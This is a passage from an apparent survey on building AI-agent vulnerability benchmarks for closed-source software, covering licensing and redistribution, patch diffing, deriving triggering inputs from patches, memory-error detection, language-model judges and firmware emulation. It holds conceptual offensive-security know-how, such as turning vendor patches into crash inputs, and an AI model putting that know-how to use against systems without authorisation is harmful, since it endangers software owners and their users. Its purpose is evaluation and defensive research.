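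Android researchers have a similar arrangement in AndroZoo, a large academic collection of app packages available to researchers who apply. An app store normally gives users a copy for their own devices, and the store's terms are not an open-source licence, so putting the package in a public container would require the developer's consent. MobileCybench avoids the problem of distributing closed-source apps because it has the source code of every app it uses.

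All these arrangements make a benchmark less convenient. A CyberGym user can download the whole suite and start, but someone repeating a test on 30 proprietary products might have to accept 30 licences, apply for access to a collection and look for files that have moved. That probably takes a few days of work, which is tolerable for a research group but discouraging for a developer who wants a score for each new model.

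### Publishing what the agents found

Publication raises fewer copyright problems, because copyright protects a program's code, not the ideas behind it. The Software Directive applies this principle to logic, algorithms and programming languages as far as they consist of ideas. A score, a description of a flaw in the author's own words and an agent-written PoC are not normally copies of the program.

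Benchmark authors like to publish full transcripts of runs so that others can check how the agent reached its answer and whether it cheated. In a binary-only task, a transcript may contain long stretches of decompiled code. Under the Top System ruling, a European team would probably have to remove at least the longer passages, which often contain the evidence readers need to judge the agent's reasoning.

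How the team obtained its information also matters. Someone who decompiles a program under Article 6 may share what they learn only as far as interoperability requires, which rules out a paper about vulnerabilities. The directive also leaves contract and trade-secret law in place, so a team that signs an agreement to get access may give up some freedom to publish. Apple's programme for security researchers, as the Eleventh Circuit describes it, offers custom iPhones in exchange for a commitment to find bugs and report them to Apple. A team that found a new flaw while running a benchmark on one of these phones would have to report it.

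Researchers also withhold material for safety reasons. Li and colleagues recorded tens of thousands of crashes, many of them caused by faulty emulation, and had not confirmed any new vulnerabilities. They could not check every crash by hand, so they publish only aggregate statistics for the unverified ones, in case some are real and exploitable. Benchmarks built on n-days need less caution because the flaws are already public, but an agent may happen to find one that isn't.

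### Withdrawn versions and live servers

A benchmark needs the vulnerable version of a program, and vendors have good reasons to stop offering it. This hardly matters for open-source software, because old versions stay in the code's public history. For a closed product, the vendor's download page may be the only lawful source. App stores usually deliver only the current release. Microsoft offers free evaluation copies of Windows, but they expire after a set period, and a recent copy may already contain the fix for the flaw the benchmark is supposed to test.

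Installing a version of iOS on a real iPhone also requires Apple's authorisation, which Apple normally stops giving for an old version some time after releasing a new one. The ticket CORSEC generates bypasses this requirement for virtual phones. A team that wants to test an old iOS flaw on real hardware needs a phone that still runs the old version.

The US rule has an exemption for preserving software that is no longer reasonably available on the market, which might cover an archive of vulnerable versions. It applies only to libraries, archives and museums that are open to the public or to outside researchers, and only to programs they acquired lawfully. Such an institution may make each copy available outside its premises to only one user at a time, for a limited period, and only if it has no notice that the user wants it for anything other than private study, scholarship or research. Benchmark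 runs could count as research, but an agent evaluation typically starts many copies of a target in parallel, and an archive with one copy could serve only one user at a time. It is also unclear whether an old version counts as unavailable when the vendor still sells a newer one.

Many phone apps are also hard to package because they do very little until the user logs in to the company's service. An agent that tests such an app against the real server is testing someone else's computer, and the security-research exemption requires the owner's authorisation. The company may also change the server to refuse connections from old versions of the app, or shut the service down, and the task then stops working even though every file in the container is intact.

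US law deals with this in one narrow case. If a game's owner has shut down the server that authenticates players, the Federal Register rule allows circumventing the check so that people can play locally or an eligible institution can preserve the game. The owner must have announced the end of support, or the server must have been down for at least six months. That provision does not cover banking or messaging apps.

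A benchmark author can write a substitute server that gives plausible answers. This takes work for every app and may distort the result. If the substitute accepts a malformed request that the real server would reject before any damage was done, the agent gets credit for an attack that would fail in practice. The agent can also miss a real flaw if it shows up only after a response the author did not think to imitate.

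### Running the target

A container uses its host's kernel, so a Windows container needs a Windows host, but most benchmark software is written for Linux. A team can run Windows on a Linux server by placing a virtual machine inside the container, as Windows Agent Arena does. The software that manages the benchmark can still start and discard each container.

Every run includes a whole operating system, which needs gigabytes of memory and disk space and takes longer to start than an ordinary container. The server must also let the container use the processor's virtualisation features, without which the emulator is very slow. The computing resources needed grow with the number of runs, so this approach would be manageable for a suite of 40 tasks but very demanding for one the size of CyberGym with several attempts at each task.

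Testing kernel flaws requires a virtual machine on any platform. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so an agent that crashed the kernel would take down the host and every other run on it. A suite of Windows kernel flaws could follow the structure of ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks, but each virtual machine would run a heavier operating system that the suite's developers would have no right to publish.

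macOS can also run in a virtual machine. The difficulty is Apple's licence, which allows it only on Apple-branded computers. A team that complies has to buy or rent Macs and can't use the servers on which it runs everything else. This condition is purely legal, but it works like a cost, because it can be satisfied with money.

Android is closer to the usual setup, since its kernel is a version of Linux. An app still can't run in an ordinary Linux container because it needs Android's system services, so testers run a complete virtual phone in an emulator. Apps that include ARM machine code need either an ARM server or a translation layer on an x86 one, and some apps won't run if they detect an emulator. The core of Android is open-source, so a benchmark author can distribute a working system image, which is not possible with Windows or iOS. However, many commercial apps also rely on Google's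 proprietary services, which the core doesn't include.

iOS combines nearly all of these difficulties. Apple restricts it to its own devices, and Corellium had to alter several of its security mechanisms to run it elsewhere. Apple does offer a simulator, but it is for developers who are building and testing their own apps, and packages from the App Store are not compiled for it. Even CORSEC didn't reproduce a complete iPhone. At the time of the lawsuit, its users could not make calls, send text messages, take photos, navigate by GPS or download apps from the App Store. A flaw in the code that handles incoming text messages might therefore be out of reach, and a tester who wanted to examine a commercial app needed another way to obtain it.

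CORSEC is also expensive. According to the Eleventh Circuit, a cloud subscription cost between $575 and $6,000 a month. The premium version for a customer's own premises started at $300,000, plus $25,000 to $50,000 for each server. Corellium had sold about 20 on-site accounts and 21 cloud accounts. The cheapest month of access cost about as much as 200 of CVE-Genie's reproductions. The two prices cover different things, since a subscriber can run many tests in a month and still has to pay for the model, but few academic groups would spend that much just to get a target started. Physical phones are an alternative for a small study, but somebody has to reset each one between runs, and a phone damaged by an agent may not recover.

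### Legal, technical and financial obstacles

Rules on reverse engineering probably keep fewer closed products out of benchmarks than one might expect. Outside researchers have published studies of Windows kernel components, Windows services and drivers, and D-Link firmware, which suggests that many teams find the legal risk acceptable. This evidence is somewhat one-sided, because projects stopped by university lawyers don't get published. But researchers would presumably have published fewer such papers if they took a ban on reverse engineering seriously.

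The limits on redistribution have a greater effect, because a benchmark suite becomes a standard when other people can download it and get the same result. Publishing links and hashes instead of the files mostly works while the files stay online, so for current products the limits are mostly an inconvenience. They become a barrier once a version is withdrawn, because a team that still has the old file may not be allowed to share it, even though the vendor no longer earns anything from it.

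Cost is the main remaining obstacle to packaging Windows programs that work offline. The virtual machines exist, and the method works in a public benchmark. CVE-Bench saved considerable expense and effort by excluding platform-dependent flaws, but the exclusion was not technically necessary. Cost is also the main obstacle for many Android apps. iOS software faces a technical limit as well as a cost, because even the paid solution lacks some functions.

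Device firmware may not start without the original hardware, even for a team with the file, the owner's permission and a large budget. An app that depends on a live server is similarly hard to package, because part of the program runs on a machine that the tester can't copy. In both cases the vendor has the missing part, so vendor cooperation would help more here than a change in copyright law.

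## Establishing the right answer without source code

Once a closed program has been packaged and started, the author of a benchmark task still has to know where the flaw is and how to tell that an agent has triggered it. Source code supplies both. In the libheif example, the fixing commit pointed to the faulty line, and the sanitizer build stopped the program when it copied too much data. For a closed product, the author has to infer the flaw's location from the vendor's update and judge success from how the unmodified program behaves.

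### Finding the fix by comparing two versions

A vendor that keeps its source private still ships its fixes in compiled form, so outsiders can compare the old and new versions. Security companies have used this technique, called patch diffing, for more than twenty years. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) describes its use on the Windows flaw behind the Blaster worm. The flaw's discoverers refused to publish any details, so a team that needed to write detection rules compared the two versions, found the change and made its own PoC.

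Comparing the files byte by byte doesn't work, because a few added instructions shift the code after them and alter addresses throughout the file. Tools such as BinDiff compare functions instead. Suppose a driver has 3,000 functions and an update changes 60 of them, one of which contains the fix. The tool has to pair each old function with its new version, and it starts with the most reliable clues:

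1. It pairs functions that have the same name in both versions. A stripped driver keeps only the names that other programs need, so this pairs 50 functions, 10 of which have changed.
2. It computes a hash of the instructions in each remaining function, leaving out the addresses. Another 2,900 functions have the same hash in both versions, so they are unchanged.
3. It compares control-flow graphs, which are maps of a function's blocks of instructions and the jumps between them. A function that has gained one check keeps most of its shape. This pairs 35 more.
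4. It uses the call graph, which records which functions call which. If an unpaired function sits between two functions that already have partners, its own partner is probably in the same position in the other version. This pairs the last 15.

There are now 60 pairs of functions that differ. The analyst can discard perhaps 40 of them, where the compiler has only chosen a different register or reordered instructions, but needs to rank the other 20. *Patch2Vuln* (David and Gervais, 2026) ranks functions higher if they have gained a length check, reserve a different amount of memory or contain a new error message such as "too large". It ranks very large functions lower if they mainly pass requests on to others. The analyst then reads from the top of the list and might find the fix in fourth place.

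Microsoft publishes symbol files with the names of many Windows functions, so the first step pairs far more functions in a Windows driver than in a typical router program.

### What spoils the comparison

The invented update repairs one flaw and changes little else. Microsoft's monthly releases combine many fixes; *Manual Patching Can't Outrun AI. Automated Remediation Can* (Patel, 2026) reports 622 in July 2026. Those fixes are spread over many files, but a single file can also change a great deal. *Patch Wednesday* (Dahan, 2025) describes a May 2025 update that modified 3,791 functions in the main Windows kernel file. Dahan's tool, PatchDiff-AI, paired two functions that were not versions of each other and analysed the difference between them.

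Skipping versions has a similar effect. David and Gervais compared pairs of Ubuntu packages, and one pair contained versions of the network tool tcpdump so far apart that 496 functions differed. None of the functions with the known security fixes reached the list of candidates. They recommend comparing adjacent versions, but the benchmark author may be unable to get every intermediate release of a closed product.

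A new compiler, or new settings for the old one, can alter nearly every function without changing what the program does. In the invented driver, most of the 2,900 hash matches would fail, and the tool would have to pair thousands of functions by shape and position. The compiler may also merge a small function into its caller, so the old version of that function has no match. Routine maintenance also produces many changes unrelated to security. David and Gervais included some updates without security fixes as controls, and one, for the image library WebP, had 727 changed functions.

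A specific advisory can narrow the search. Microsoft described the flaw in the May 2025 kernel update as an integer underflow that discloses information over an adjacent network, which does little to narrow down 3,791 functions. In April 2025, Microsoft fixed five flaws in its window manager with the same weakness category, so an analyst could find all five fixes and still not know which CVE each one belongs to.

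Some fixes have no advisory because the vendor found the flaw internally and repaired it silently. Diffing can reveal such a change, but an outsider can't look up whether the vendor considered it a security fix.

Microsoft often ships a fix behind a feature flag, a switch that lets it return to the old code if the new code causes trouble. The updated file therefore contains both versions, and the flag makes the fix easier to find. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* describes a diffing system, WinDiffer, that can start from the functions that read these flags and follow their callers to the changed code. By default, though, it has a language model sort through all the changed functions. An agent then traces each lead to a vulnerability, and the researchers review every result by hand. They ended up with 228 dated fixes in eleven of the twelve Windows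 components they studied.

### From a patch to a triggering input

Knowing which function changed doesn't give the author an input that triggers the flaw. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, showed that software could sometimes derive one from the patch. Their goal was essentially to pass a differential test. Given an old program *P* and a fixed program *P′*, they looked for an input *x* that breaks a safety rule *φ* only in the old one:

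*φ*(*P*(*x*)) = unsafe and *φ*(*P′*(*x*)) = safe

The rule can be anything that a monitor can check while the program runs, such as whether it misuses a pointer.

The method relies on programmers often repairing a flaw by adding a check. In the paper's main example, a program adds 2 or 3 to a 32-bit number and reserves that much memory. If the number is close to the largest possible value, the sum wraps round to almost zero and the program reserves far too little. The fixed version checks that the sum is larger than the original number before reserving memory. An input that fails this check will probably break the old version.

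The system describes the path to the new check as a formula. It then uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints, to produce an input that reaches the check and fails it. Finally, it runs the old program on that input to see whether the flaw is real. This also removes meaningless differences, such as a compiler replacing *i* > 10 with *i* − 1 > 9.

Brumley and colleagues tried the method on five flaws that Microsoft had patched:

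| Flaw | Changes found | Time to compare versions | Shortest time to generate an input | How the team confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in a Windows interface library | 21 changed functions, 5 new | 372 s | 6 s | Automatic detector |
| File disclosure in the ASP.NET web filter | 4 changed functions, 1 new | 17 s | 12 s | By hand |
| Endless loop in network code (IGMP) | 1 changed function | 157 s | 29 s | By hand |
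| Integer overflow in the graphics system | 5 new checks | 109 s | 10 s | Automatic detector |
| Buffer overflow in PNG images | 1 changed function | 27 s | 104 s | Automatic detector |

The whole process took between half a minute and just over six minutes per flaw, although no single variant of the method worked on all five. If the system had begun with the functions that changed least, the right check would have been the first or third it tried. But these patches changed very little else, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on an update with thousands of changes. The method also can't handle a fix that only enlarges a buffer, because there is no new check to fail.

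Errata Security objected that the paper's title overstates what it does. It said that turning a patch into an exploit takes five steps, and that the paper automates only the step of finding which values trigger the changed code, which usually takes a specialist a couple of minutes. It considered the hard part to be building a file or network packet that reaches that code. The objection is partly fair, since many of the runs started from a recording of the program handling a normal input that a person had chosen, and for a library the result may be a set of function arguments instead of a complete file. However, the team did take control of the program in the three memory-corruption cases, after repeated attempts. The objection also matters less for a benchmark, because its author needs a trigger, not a working exploit.

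### Language models as patch analysts

The 2008 system looked for one pattern, an added check, whereas a language model can in principle read any change and explain what it repairs. *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection* (Li, 2025) built a set of 19,448 compiled patches and tested 19 code models on it. Without further training, the models performed poorly at recognising security patches, and more elaborate prompts did not solve the problem.

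David and Gervais gave a newer model, GPT-5.5, a harder task and better tools. It received old and new versions of Ubuntu packages, without source code, advisories or web access, and had to identify the repaired function and the type of flaw. It found the function in 10 of 20 security updates and named an acceptable cause in 11. In six of the ten failures, the list of candidates omitted the right function, and in another, the material given to the model left out that function's code. The model therefore located 10 of the 13 fixes whose code it received. File names and messages in the programs were visible, so it may have recalled some published flaws from its training.

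The model classified all five control packages as unknown instead of inventing a vulnerability. Two were easy tests because the old and new programs were identical.

PatchDiff-AI started with more information, namely a CVE and Microsoft's description of it. Dahan reports that, on three months of Windows 11 updates, it found the right file in 88.6% of cases, the right function in 83.9% and the right root cause in 71.4%. These are the company's own figures, from selected reports that its researchers checked by hand.

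The percentages are also easy to misread. They are consistent with a sample of 35 reports in which the tool found the right file in 31, the right function in 26 of those 31, and the right cause in 25 of those 26. That would explain why Dahan puts the model's success rate at about 96% when it has the right code. If this reading is correct, the tool found the right function in 74% of all reports, not 84%.

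Most failures in both studies seem to have occurred before the model had the relevant code, so better diffing would probably help more than a better model. Neither system is accurate enough to write an answer key on its own. A key with the wrong cause for more than a quarter of its tasks would mark many good answers as wrong, so WinDiffer's hand review is important.

Finding the fix also didn't lead to inputs that triggered the flaw. None of David and Gervais's runs caused a crash. For the XML library Expat, the model identified the right function and the right type of flaw, but 41 test inputs showed no difference between the old and new versions.

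### Memory errors that leave no trace

An input may fail to crash a program because it never reaches the flaw. It may also trigger the flaw without any visible effect.

A processor normally stops a program only when the program touches memory the operating system has not made available to it. The system allocates memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the program divides these into smaller blocks. Suppose a program requests 100 bytes and gets 112, because the memory manager rounds up to a multiple of 16. Writing 8 bytes too many does no harm because they land in unused space, but writing 40 too many damages the next block, and the program may crash much later in unrelated code or not at all. Reading past the end usually returns the wrong data without a crash. When a program uses a block after releasing it (a use-after-free), the old contents are often still there.

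Some flaws also depend on timing, so the same input can crash the target in one run and not the next. *Inside the Fix* (Dahan, 2025) analyses a use-after-free in a Windows network driver that results from a race condition, where the outcome depends on the order in which two operations run.

Testers without source code can still add some checks for memory errors. A heap checker changes how the system allocates memory. Driver Verifier, which comes with Windows, can put each block a driver allocates on its own page next to an inaccessible one, so an overrun causes an immediate crash. Binary instrumentation adds checks to the machine code, often while the program runs. Valgrind, a widely used instrumentation tool for Linux, records every heap block and checks memory accesses against that record. An emulator-based sanitizer performs similar checks in an emulator, so it is suitable for firmware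 built for another processor. The tester has to specify which functions allocate and free memory, and in a stripped image someone must find those functions first.

| Method | What it detects | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| No added checks | Access to forbidden memory; damage that later causes a crash | Small overruns, most stray reads |
| Heap checker with forbidden pages | Heap overruns and use-after-free, when they happen | Overruns into rounding space, errors on the stack |
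| Binary instrumentation | Heap overruns, use-after-free, use of uninitialised data | Overruns between variables on the stack, accesses that land in another valid block |
| Emulator-based sanitizer | Mostly the same heap errors, including in firmware | The same, plus errors in blocks from a memory manager it doesn't recognise |
| Compiler sanitizer (needs source) | Heap, stack and global-variable errors | Overruns from one field to the next within a structure |

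The compiler sanitizer does better on the stack (the memory for a function's local variables) because the compiler has the size of every variable. A stripped file no longer contains that information.

*Veritas* describes a case in which binary instrumentation identified an error much more precisely than a crash alone would have. A library that reads scientific data files multiplied a count by eight to calculate how much memory it needed, and the result wrapped round to zero. Valgrind reported an 8-byte write directly after a block of size zero.

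Additional checks can also hide a crash. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* replays each agent's PoC on four fresh virtual machines, two of them with Driver Verifier switched on. Of 262 accepted reports tested both with and without the Verifier, 5 caused a crash only with it and 19 only without it. The Verifier changes memory layout and timing, which some crashes depend on. The 5 probably understates the benefit of a heap checker, because agents had to submit a PoC that crashed the system, and few would have reported an error that had no visible effect. Repeating the replay also helps, because a single replay would have reproduced only about 89% of the accepted reports.

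### Whether it was the right bug

An agent can crash a target without finding the flaw that the task is about. With an open-source target, a sanitizer report helps show whether the agent found that flaw, as in the hidden instrumented builds of Wijayadi and colleagues. A closed-source task can also use a differential test against the vendor's fixed version, but the test has to rely on crashes without sanitizer reports.

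Large updates make this test less reliable. In the Windows kernel study, nine months of updates stopped 54 PoCs from working for flaws that could have given an attacker control or higher privileges. In 48 cases, an update had repaired the flaw the agent reported. In the other six, a different change blocked the input before it reached the flaw. Another 20 PoCs that caused simple crashes also stopped working, but only 10 of them matched a fix for the reported flaw. A differential test would have accepted all 74 PoCs as triggers for repaired flaws, and as many as 16 of those results could have been wrong.

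The benchmark therefore uses a language model, GPT-6 Sol, as a judge. The judge reads the agent's explanation and the crash records from the replays, but not the PoC, and decides whether the explanation matches the records. It also identifies duplicate reports, treating two reports as the same bug if one minimal fix would stop both. Comparing the functions running at the time of the crash works less well. For 48 reproductions of ten known bugs, that method counted 20 bugs, while the judge recognised every duplicate. The judge also rejected all 30 real crashes that the researchers had paired with a false explanation.

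Those tests are probably easier than real cases, because the researchers wrote the false explanations themselves and did not test different bugs with similar crashes. The judge is also the model that found the most bugs, although Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same verdicts. In the main experiment, 56 of the 58 rejected reports never produced a crash when replayed. Human reviewers changed 64 of 1,226 verdicts across both experiments, nearly all about severity or duplicates.

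### Flaws that never crash

Brumley and colleagues had no automatic detector for two of their five flaws. The ASP.NET filter was supposed to block requests for protected folders, but it missed addresses written with backslashes instead of forward slashes, so the server sent out private files. No memory error occurred, and the server kept running normally. The network flaw put Windows into an endless loop, which a memory checker doesn't detect either. The recent Windows kernel benchmark would not count that flaw because it excludes hangs, even though the driver concerned, `tcpip.sys`, is one of its targets.

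Detecting authentication and logic flaws requires an oracle that checks whether someone did something they were not permitted to do. The benchmark author can place a secret in a protected folder and check whether a visitor without a password obtains it, or check for unauthorised changes on the server, as CVE-Bench does. On a closed appliance, the author also needs a way to inspect its state.

These oracles cover only the rules that someone thought to write down. *MobileCybench*, for example, gives credit only for flaws that violate one of its prepared checks. Whoever writes the rules also has to know what the product is supposed to do. A router page that displays the model number without a login may be intentional, and a hidden support account could be a documented service feature or a serious flaw. For an n-day, the advisory usually settles whether the behavior is a flaw, but for a new finding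 in a closed product, often only the vendor can determine this.

### What the vendor or an analyst has to add

An author who can run a closed program and has a copy of its update can confirm without help that an input crashes the unmodified product, that the crash recurs, and that it stops after the update. The author can also detect unauthorised effects that are visible from outside. These checks are enough for a task that accepts any genuine flaw of those kinds.

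A task about a specific CVE also needs a human analyst to connect the CVE to a changed function and confirm that the agent's input reaches it. David and Gervais had people do this for Ubuntu packages using the published source patches. For Windows, analysts have only the compiled code and the advisory.

Updates can't provide a complete answer key, because they reveal only the flaws that the vendor has fixed. In the Windows kernel study's main experiment, the PoCs for 110 of the 248 findings still crashed a build nine months newer. A benchmark that gave credit only for flaws on its list of 228 fixes would have marked those 110 findings, or 44%, as wrong.

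The vendor could fill most of these gaps. It can compile the product with a sanitizer, match each fix to its CVE, list the silent fixes and say what behaviour it intended. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes the company's scans of its own private code, where every finding has an owner and goes through triage. Microsoft can therefore grade an answer much more reliably than an outside team can, but outsiders would have to trust the resulting score.

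## Emulating firmware: methods and measured success rates

A crash test needs a running target. Windows drivers run in an ordinary virtual machine, but vendors build each router firmware image for a particular circuit board, and many of these images fail to start on a server. The failure rate depends on which images are tested and what counts as running. Published success rates for FirmAE, a widely used emulation tool, range from under 10% to 79%.

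### Why firmware fails away from its device

The processor is the most obvious difference and often the easiest to deal with. QEMU, a free emulator that most rehosting tools rely on, translates MIPS or ARM instructions into ones the server can run. But chips of the same family still differ. An emulated WAVLINK NU516U1 router crashed at start-up until the agents in *FirmCure* set QEMU to imitate a specific MIPS model.

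The kernel is harder to run in an emulator because vendors compile Linux for the chips on their own boards. In *Towards Automated Dynamic Analysis for Linux-based Embedded Firmware*, Chen, Egele and colleagues (2016) explain that such a kernel crashes on an emulated platform. A PC can identify most attached devices by querying them, but an embedded device's peripherals are fixed, as Chen and colleagues point out, so the vendor can hard-code their addresses.

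Some programs bypass the kernel and read the hardware directly. For example, the web server alphafs reads the flash chip's manufacturer and product numbers from a fixed memory address, and exits if it doesn't find a chip it supports.

Missing settings are another problem. The factory stores values such as network addresses in the device's NVRAM, so the image on the vendor's website may lack them. An average image can look up hundreds of these values at start-up. If the emulator returns an empty value, a program may crash or pass it to another program as a faulty argument.

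The firmware also configures network interfaces that the emulator may not have. A typical home router has at least four Ethernet interfaces, and a camera has one. If the number or names of the emulator's interfaces don't match the firmware's configuration, the web server may start normally at an address that nobody outside the emulator can reach.

*FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes how these failures cascade. A missing setting can leave an interface without an address, which keeps the web server from starting. Repairing one fault often reveals another.

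### Firmadyne's pipeline

In 2016, Chen and colleagues released Firmadyne, which they describe as the first system to emulate whole Linux-based firmware images automatically. They downloaded 23,035 images from 42 vendors and put them through the same steps:

1. Firmadyne unpacks the image and looks for the root filesystem, the directory tree that holds the device's programs and settings. It counts this step as successful if it finds at least four standard Linux directories.
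2. It reads the header of a program file to identify the type of processor.
3. It replaces the vendor's kernel with one compiled for a board that QEMU can imitate. Linux developers keep the interface between the kernel and ordinary programs stable, so the vendor's programs usually run on the new kernel.
4. It loads a substitute for the library through which programs read NVRAM. The substitute returns values from the lists of defaults that many vendors leave in the image.
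5. It boots the firmware for 60 seconds and records which addresses the firmware assigns and which interfaces it joins together.
6. It builds a matching virtual network, boots the firmware again, sends it a ping (a short message that asks for a reply) and scans for open ports.

Only 9,486 images, or 41%, got through the first step, unpacking. The rest included encrypted files, partial updates, firmware that isn't based on Linux, and filesystems in formats the tool didn't recognise. Three processor types covered 90.8% of the images, so the second step lost far fewer. At least 52.6% of the unpacked images read NVRAM through the library that Firmadyne replaces, and the team believes that NVRAM failures explain many of the later losses.

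Chen and colleagues then ran 74 exploits, 60 of them already known, against the emulated devices and found 887 images vulnerable to at least one. A working exploit is better evidence of successful emulation than a successful boot, because an exploit works only if the vulnerable program is running.

However, replacing the kernel also removes any flaw in the vendor's kernel or in a module written for it. One example is NetUSB, a third-party module in which researchers had found a remotely exploitable buffer overflow. NetUSB made up less than 0.2% of the kernel modules in the collection, so dropping it has little effect on a survey of thousands of images, but a benchmark task about that overflow would have no target.

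The pipeline also needed manual work. To satisfy alphafs, the team changed sixteen bytes in QEMU's source code, which helped 138 images. To improve the success rate further, an analyst had to read the logs of failed runs and fix one cause, which often revealed another.

### FirmAE: 79% on one collection, 25% on another

*FirmAE* (2020) tested emulation on 1,124 firmware images from routers and cameras made by eight large manufacturers. Firmadyne ran 183 of them (16.28%), while the paper's new tool, also called FirmAE, ran 892 (79.36%).

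FirmAE achieved this by giving up some fidelity to the real device. Its developers studied failures in 437 images and wrote five groups of rules that work around common problems. According to a reader's notes on *FirmAE*, these problems are a wrong start-up order or missing files, mismatched network interfaces, missing or unusual NVRAM functions, unsupported kernel features, and minor faults such as missing commands or bad timing. For example, if the firmware configures its network in a way the emulator can't support, FirmAE substitutes a configuration that works. The goal is a web interface that an analyst can test, even if the firmware would reach that point differently on the real device.

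The rise from 16% to 79% is real for that collection. When Shen and colleagues reran FirmAE on 1,122 images from its public benchmark, 891 (79.4%) produced a working web service. On LFwC, a larger public collection of Linux firmware, FirmAE produced a web service for 2,557 (25.49%) of the 10,033 images they could still download.

The drop also appears within the same brands, so unfamiliar manufacturers don't explain it. FirmAE's rate for D-Link was 88.2% on its own benchmark and 6.8% on LFwC, and for Netgear it fell from 89.6% to 34.5%. Shen and colleagues say the older benchmark closely matches FirmAE's original rules, so the tool probably did well there partly because its developers had seen similar images. LFwC also contains many images that even the newer tool couldn't unpack.

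The 79% should therefore not be used as an estimate for a new set of router images. FirmAE is still a common starting point, and *Improvement for Embedded Firmware Emulation Applying FirmAE* (Kuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes work to extend it.

### Running one service, or measuring partial progress

Testing a flaw in a router's web server may not require booting the whole router. QEMU can run a single MIPS or ARM program and pass its system calls to the host computer's kernel. Chen and colleagues considered this approach for Firmadyne but rejected it, partly because programs depend on files that other programs create. For example, the web server of the D-Link DIR-865L needs a configuration file that a start-up script writes at each boot, so the file is missing if the server runs alone.

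Greenhouse, a 2023 tool, runs one service in this way and tries to supply what is missing. According to *FirmCure*, Greenhouse sorts hardware dependencies into eight types and has ten prepared ways to intercept them. Firmwell, from 2026, first runs the firmware's own start-up routine so that the configuration files and supporting programs exist, then repairs what fails. In a test on 14,049 images, Firmwell got 6,490 services running, compared with 3,962 for Greenhouse and 3,581 for FirmAE. It was also faster, averaging 12 minutes.

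A single service would be a good target for many benchmark tasks. Fewer unrelated programs have to run, so fewer can fail, and the task author knows exactly which program the agent should attack. A single service is less suitable for flaws that involve several programs, and it can't reproduce flaws in the vendor's kernel because it runs on the host's kernel.

Pandawan takes the opposite approach and tries to run more of the image, including the vendor's kernel modules. Its evaluation also measures success differently, by how many programs start, how many modules load and how much code runs, so an image that stops just before its web server appears scores higher than one that crashes at once. On 1,520 images, Pandawan ran up to 6% more programs than earlier whole-system tools and 21% more of their code. Yet in the test on 14,049 images it got only 810 services running, so a tool can evidently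 run more of an image and still do poorly at producing a service to attack.

Vendor kernels may also be easier to emulate than they look. *FirmGuide* found that a Linux kernel needs complete imitations of only a few peripherals, such as the timer and the interrupt controller, which signals the processor when a device needs attention. For others, including the network card and flash memory, minimal versions with the right initial values are enough to start the kernel. However, a minimal network card may not carry an attacker's traffic.

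### Language-model agents that repair failed runs

FirmAE's rules cover failures that its developers had already seen. A language model can read the log of an unfamiliar failure, look through the firmware's scripts and suggest a repair, much as Firmadyne's analysts did by hand. Two systems from 2026 use agents for this.

FirmPilot divides the work among five agents. One searches the web for information about the device, one decides which repair to try next, and the other three repair start-up files, NVRAM values and network settings. The agents can only propose changes in a structured form, such as an NVRAM setting with its value and the evidence for it, and ordinary software checks and applies them. The system then boots the image again to see whether the change helped.

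On one ASUS modem, the web server started after FirmPilot reconstructed 198 NVRAM values. The researchers also replaced each agent in turn with fixed rules. Replacing the planning agent stopped 2,472 of the 5,256 successful images from producing a web service, and replacing the NVRAM agent stopped 2,003. The order of repairs seems to matter more than any one kind of repair.

*FirmCure* gives its agents more freedom. It first works out which start-up programs depend on missing hardware and writes a reduced start-up script without them. If the image still fails, its agents adjust QEMU or repair the filesystem, and then deal with programs that crash or hang. Of its 21 images, six needed only the new script and twelve needed repairs after booting, mostly to files. A TP-Link camera, for instance, waited endlessly for a marker file, and creating the file fixed this.

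| | FirmPilot | *FirmCure* |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10,033 images from 9 vendors | 21 images from 10 vendors |
| Time limit per image | 40 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Network works, FirmAE | 39.3% | 71.4% |
| Network works, new system | 71.9% | 100% |
| Web interface works, FirmAE | 25.5% | 9.5% |
| Web interface works, new system | 52.4% | 90.5% |
| Average use of the model per image | 12,400 tokens | About 1.6 million tokens, or $2.18, on six images |

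*FirmCure*'s 90.5% and FirmPilot's 52.4% come from different samples and different tests, so they don't show which system is better. *FirmCure* succeeded on 19 of 21 images that its developers chose for variety, while FirmPilot's rate covers a whole public collection, including images that nobody could unpack. On its own sample, *FirmCure* did better than Greenhouse, which got two web interfaces working, and Firmwell, which got four. To count a web interface as working, Shen and colleagues accept any readable web response, even a login prompt, whereas *FirmCure* requires the server to handle tasks such as logging in or retrieving settings.

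*FirmCure* used about 130 times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) per image as FirmPilot, but its cost is still low. The six images cost between $1.18 and $3.74 each and took 13 to 27 minutes each. These costs assume that output tokens are priced at less than a fifth of the rate for input tokens, although output usually costs more than input. If output tokens cost three times as much as input tokens, the average cost per image would rise by only about 21 cents, because most of the tokens are logs and files that the model reads.

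Shen and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a general coding agent, on all 10,033 images. It got a web service from 545 (5.4%), using 3.6 million tokens per image, and did worse than FirmAE, which uses no language model. However, the team reports using the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for all its agents, so the result reflects the scaffold more than the abilities of the strongest models. General agents can also succeed without a special framework, as GLM-5.2 did with the D-Link DIR-X3260 in ReproBench. Claude Code succeeded on 231 images where FirmPilot failed, so a benchmark author could reasonably try both.

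Agents haven't removed the older obstacles. Of the 4,777 images on which FirmPilot failed, 1,675 failed at unpacking or registration, 498 because of their processor type, and 2,604 while running. The two routers on which *FirmCure* failed, a Xiaomi and a Netgear, both opened a web port, but the Xiaomi's server crashed when it handled a request, and the Netgear's pages couldn't communicate with the programs behind them.

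### Microcontrollers

All these systems are designed for devices that run Linux. Many smaller devices, such as sensors and industrial controllers, use a microcontroller, a single chip that combines a processor, memory and peripherals. Its firmware is usually one program that contains the application, the drivers and sometimes a small real-time operating system. Replacing the kernel while keeping the application is impossible because there is no clear boundary between them.

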